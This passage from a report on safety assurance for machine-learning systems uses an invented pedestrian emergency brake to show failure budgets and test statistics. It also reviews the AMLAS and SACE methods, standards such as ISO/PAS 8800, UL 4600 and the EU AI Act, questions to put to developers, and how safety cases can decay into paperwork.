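The argument for the first claim is that an approach fails only if the system detects late, the brakes are weak or the driver overrides them. The total failure rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates of those three events. The manufacturer allocates half of the allowed total to the learned component, or one late detection in 2,000 approaches, and the other half to the brakes and the driver. All the figures here are invented.

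| Supporting claim | Evidence | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| No other cause of failure matters | Hazard analysis, operational design domain (ODD), notes from watching streets | Reasonable, but nobody can prove such a list complete |
| The learned component detects the pedestrian late at most once in 2,000 approaches | 6,000 staged or recorded approaches without a late detection | Just enough for 95% confidence |
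| The test approaches resemble the streets where owners drive | Description of the data, traffic counts from five towns | Good by day; only 120 approaches show a child in the rain after dark |
| After detection, the car stops within 20 m | Measured delay of 0.3 seconds; braking of 8 m/s² on dry roads and 5 m/s² on wet ones | 16.2 m dry, 19.4 m wet |
| Drivers don't override the brake | Trial in which none of 60 drivers did | Weakest link: up to 5% of drivers might |
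| The car rarely brakes hard for nothing | 300,000 km of silent running without a false command | Just enough for 95% confidence |
| Outside the stated conditions, the driver knows not to rely on the brake | Tests of the warning in fog and with a dirty lens | Covers only the conditions that the testers tried |
| All this stays true after release | Monitoring plan, change records | A promise until data arrive from the road |

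By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 60 drivers overrides the system shows only that fewer than about 5% would, and that limit is 50 times the failure rate allowed for the whole system. Another million pictures for the detector would not lower it. A larger trial would be impractical, because showing a rate below one in 2,000 would take 6,000 drivers, and each driver can be surprised only once. The manufacturer could change the design so that only a full press of the accelerator cancels an emergency stop, but it would still need evidence of how often startled drivers press that hard. It could also add "unless the driver overrides it" to the claim, which would be honest but would leave the buyer to find out how often drivers do so.

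The table shows two other weaknesses. For a child in the rain after dark, 120 approaches without a late detection can only support an upper limit of 2.5% on the late-detection rate, compared with 0.05% overall. On wet roads, the stopping margin is so small that a new model adding 0.05 seconds to the delay would use it up.

### The scope of AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York publish a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for writing a safety case for one learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The developer first defines the component's role in the system, then turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component. In the next three stages, the developer justifies the data, the training and the verification.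 In the last, the developer checks that the component still meets the system's requirements once it is built in.

For the brake, AMLAS would cover the rows on late detections and test data. It would take the 20 m as given, so an error in the stopping distance would go undetected. Paterson and colleagues insist, though, that safety claims make sense only in a context. They give the example of a road sign that applies only to cars leaving a motorway. A detector that reads the sign correctly but gets its location wrong could make a car stop abruptly on the main carriageway.

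SACE starts from the concept for the whole system and works down to the requirements for its subsystems. Hawkins and colleagues divide the top-level argument into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it, whether a person has taken over as planned or the system has left by accident. They also mark points where the developer must justify confidence in a document, for instance by explaining why the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.

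Even SACE, which York updated in July 2026, covers only work done before deployment. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, so somebody else has to decide whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake. It is a useful example for an assessor who has never seen such a case. It can't show that a real car would stop, because it covers only that component and the brake ran only in a simulator.

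### Older assumptions about assurance

In a traditional safety case, engineers specify what each part does, show that it does so and freeze the design. The January 2026 proposal by Lee and colleagues lists several reasons why this approach suits generative AI poorly, besides the unannounced updates and variable behaviour already described. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list every hazard at the design stage. Often there is no agreed right answer to score against, so they compare the model with existing staff or software that nobody certified. Evidence from one arrangement of prompts, documents and tools may not hold in another, as one model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

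Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates that start with the kind of claim. For the hospital's discharge letters, a developer might claim that they are at least as accurate as letters written by doctors, that they are safe for adult patients on general wards, or that the software cannot send a letter by itself. The last claim can rest on an external limit, such as having no connection to the email system, or on the model's tendency to refuse. An assessor can confirm by inspection that the connection is missing, but to check the refusals, testers have to try hard to persuade the model to send a letter.

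Argument by comparison needs the most care. In one form that Lee and colleagues list, system X is said to be safe because it resembles system Y, which is safe. Boeing used this argument when it cited the tanker's good record in support of the 737 MAX.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparisons often lacked a numerical limit or an account of how well tested the baseline was. Many cases omitted how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. The proposed templates therefore require a developer to state the baseline and limit, the quality of the evidence, and the events that should trigger a new check.

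An assessor can make these sensible demands without adopting the rest of the scheme. The counts are less reliable than they look because the researchers inferred the categories of some studies, which they acknowledge can introduce bias. Their demonstration uses a government system for evaluating tenders. It is still unclear whether cases written this way expose more faults than others.

### What current rules examine

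A carmaker would probably start with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO's voluntary specification for AI in mass-produced vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument, or safety case, about the vehicle's AI elements. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level standards, chiefly ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that fall short without malfunctioning. An assessor who sees only the ISO/PAS 8800 documents therefore hasn't seen where the requirements came from. The specification also covers the period after release, including field data, retraining and periodic re-evaluation of the argument. ISO already lists it for revision.

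UL 4600, an American standard, concerns the safety case for a whole vehicle. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it covers products that operate without human supervision, so it suits a robotaxi better than a brake that assists a driver. Much of it lists points that the case should address. The scope clause in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient". The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, according to Underwriters Laboratories, so two assessors could both follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same car.

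The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. An applicant has to describe the intended operation and its limits, justify the data and training, assess safety, consider how crews will use the system, and plan which data to record in service. The guidance isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA asked for comments on a first proposal for detailed AI specifications. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that EASA's earlier guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, although NASA reports had recommended them.

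The FDA's guidance on medical devices is also non-binding. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the clinical workflow, the users and the data, test how people perform with the device where that matters, and consider a plan for monitoring it. Under final guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists future modifications, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on benefit and risk. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. For a sepsis model retrained on local patients, the assessor should check whether the plan includes tests of the number of alerts per nurse as well as accuracy.

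The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, and it legally requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks from that use and from foreseeable misuse. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and must collect data on its performance throughout its life. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what a human checker needs, but the Act sets no minimum time per case. A hospital that allows one minute for a check that takes five would have to argue that it is still giving the checker the necessary support.

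These high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft stay under vehicle and aviation law, so the pedestrian brake has no direct deadline under the Act. The European Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

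| Rule or guidance | Model or learned component | Finished device | Device in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | In detail | Mostly left to other standards | Field data and re-approval of the AI elements |
| UL 4600 | As part of the argument | Yes, without a pass mark | As part of the argument |
| EASA guidance | In detail | Yes, including human factors | Plans for recording data |
| FDA guidance | Yes | Yes, its main subject | User tests and monitoring, mostly as recommendations |
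| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Data and accuracy | Yes, for its intended purpose | Duties for provider and user, once they apply |

None of these texts sets a maximum failure rate for the brake, so a buyer who reads "conforms to ISO/PAS 8800" in a brochure still has to ask what the brake's failure rate is.

### Questions for the developer

A team that has worked only on the model will find these questions hard to answer well. The answer to each should already be in a document, so a long wait for that document is some evidence that the work has not been done.

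| Question | Where the answer should be | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which losses must the system prevent, and who chose them? | Hazard analysis | "Misclassification" |
| What keeps the system out of conditions it can't handle? | ODD and test report for the detector that enforces it | "The manual tells users not to" |
| Where does the model's accuracy target come from? | Failure budget | "It beats the previous version" |
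| What is the result in the worst condition, and from how many cases? | Component test report | One average |
| Which results come from the complete system, in the version on sale? | Closed-loop and physical test reports | Results from an older version |
| What did users do when the output was wrong? | Report on user trials | "A human checks everything" |
| What happens to cases in which the system gives no answer? | Description of the workflow | "We excluded those from the score" |
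| Which assumption has proved false so far, and what changed as a result? | Assumption register | "None" |
| Which test results did the last update invalidate? | Change record | "It was only a new model" |
| Who may switch the system off, and at what measured value? | Monitoring plan | "We would call a meeting" |

If the answer to the question about assumptions is "none", a three-month-old project may really have had no surprises, but after two years on public roads or busy wards, it is more likely that nobody has been checking.

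### When the safety case is only paperwork

Critics have long complained that safety cases deal badly with uncertainty and invite confirmation bias. A developer who has already decided to sell a product will look for evidence that it is safe, and can usually find some. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists both objections, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and a dependence on the culture of regulation.

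On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and they left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that people would look for risks instead of documenting safety.

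Independent review is a common reply to the criticism. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which endorsed the work without examining it properly, so independent approval is not enough. Reviewers need time, access to raw data and the power to hold up a release. It also helps if they collect some data themselves, as the National Academies committee wants verification teams to do. The EU AI Act doesn't require independent review for most of the high-risk uses it lists, and lets providers assess their own compliance instead.

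A developer can also record doubts beside each claim. For the brake, one doubt might be that the 60 drivers knew they were in an experiment and may have been unusually alert. The developer then has to answer the doubt, test it, or leave it open where the buyer can see it. If the case for a new product contains no open doubts, the assessor should suspect that some were removed and ask who removed them.

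A third safeguard is to decide before a test what result would overturn the claim. Leveson has argued for years that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, since people who set out to show the opposite tend to succeed. Some arithmetic shows why the decision has to come first. A detector that is late exactly once in 2,000 approaches has about a 5% chance of completing 6,000 without a late detection. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed attempt and starts again, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is

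1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

If a safety case contains only a successful attempt, the assessor can't tell from it whether the team left out failed ones. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of every attempt, including abandoned ones. The developer should also have agreed in advance how many more approaches a single late detection would require.

Answering the questions in the table above can also become mere paperwork once developers learn which answers assessors like. It is harder to prepare for an assessor who picks ten of the 6,000 approaches at random and watches the recordings.
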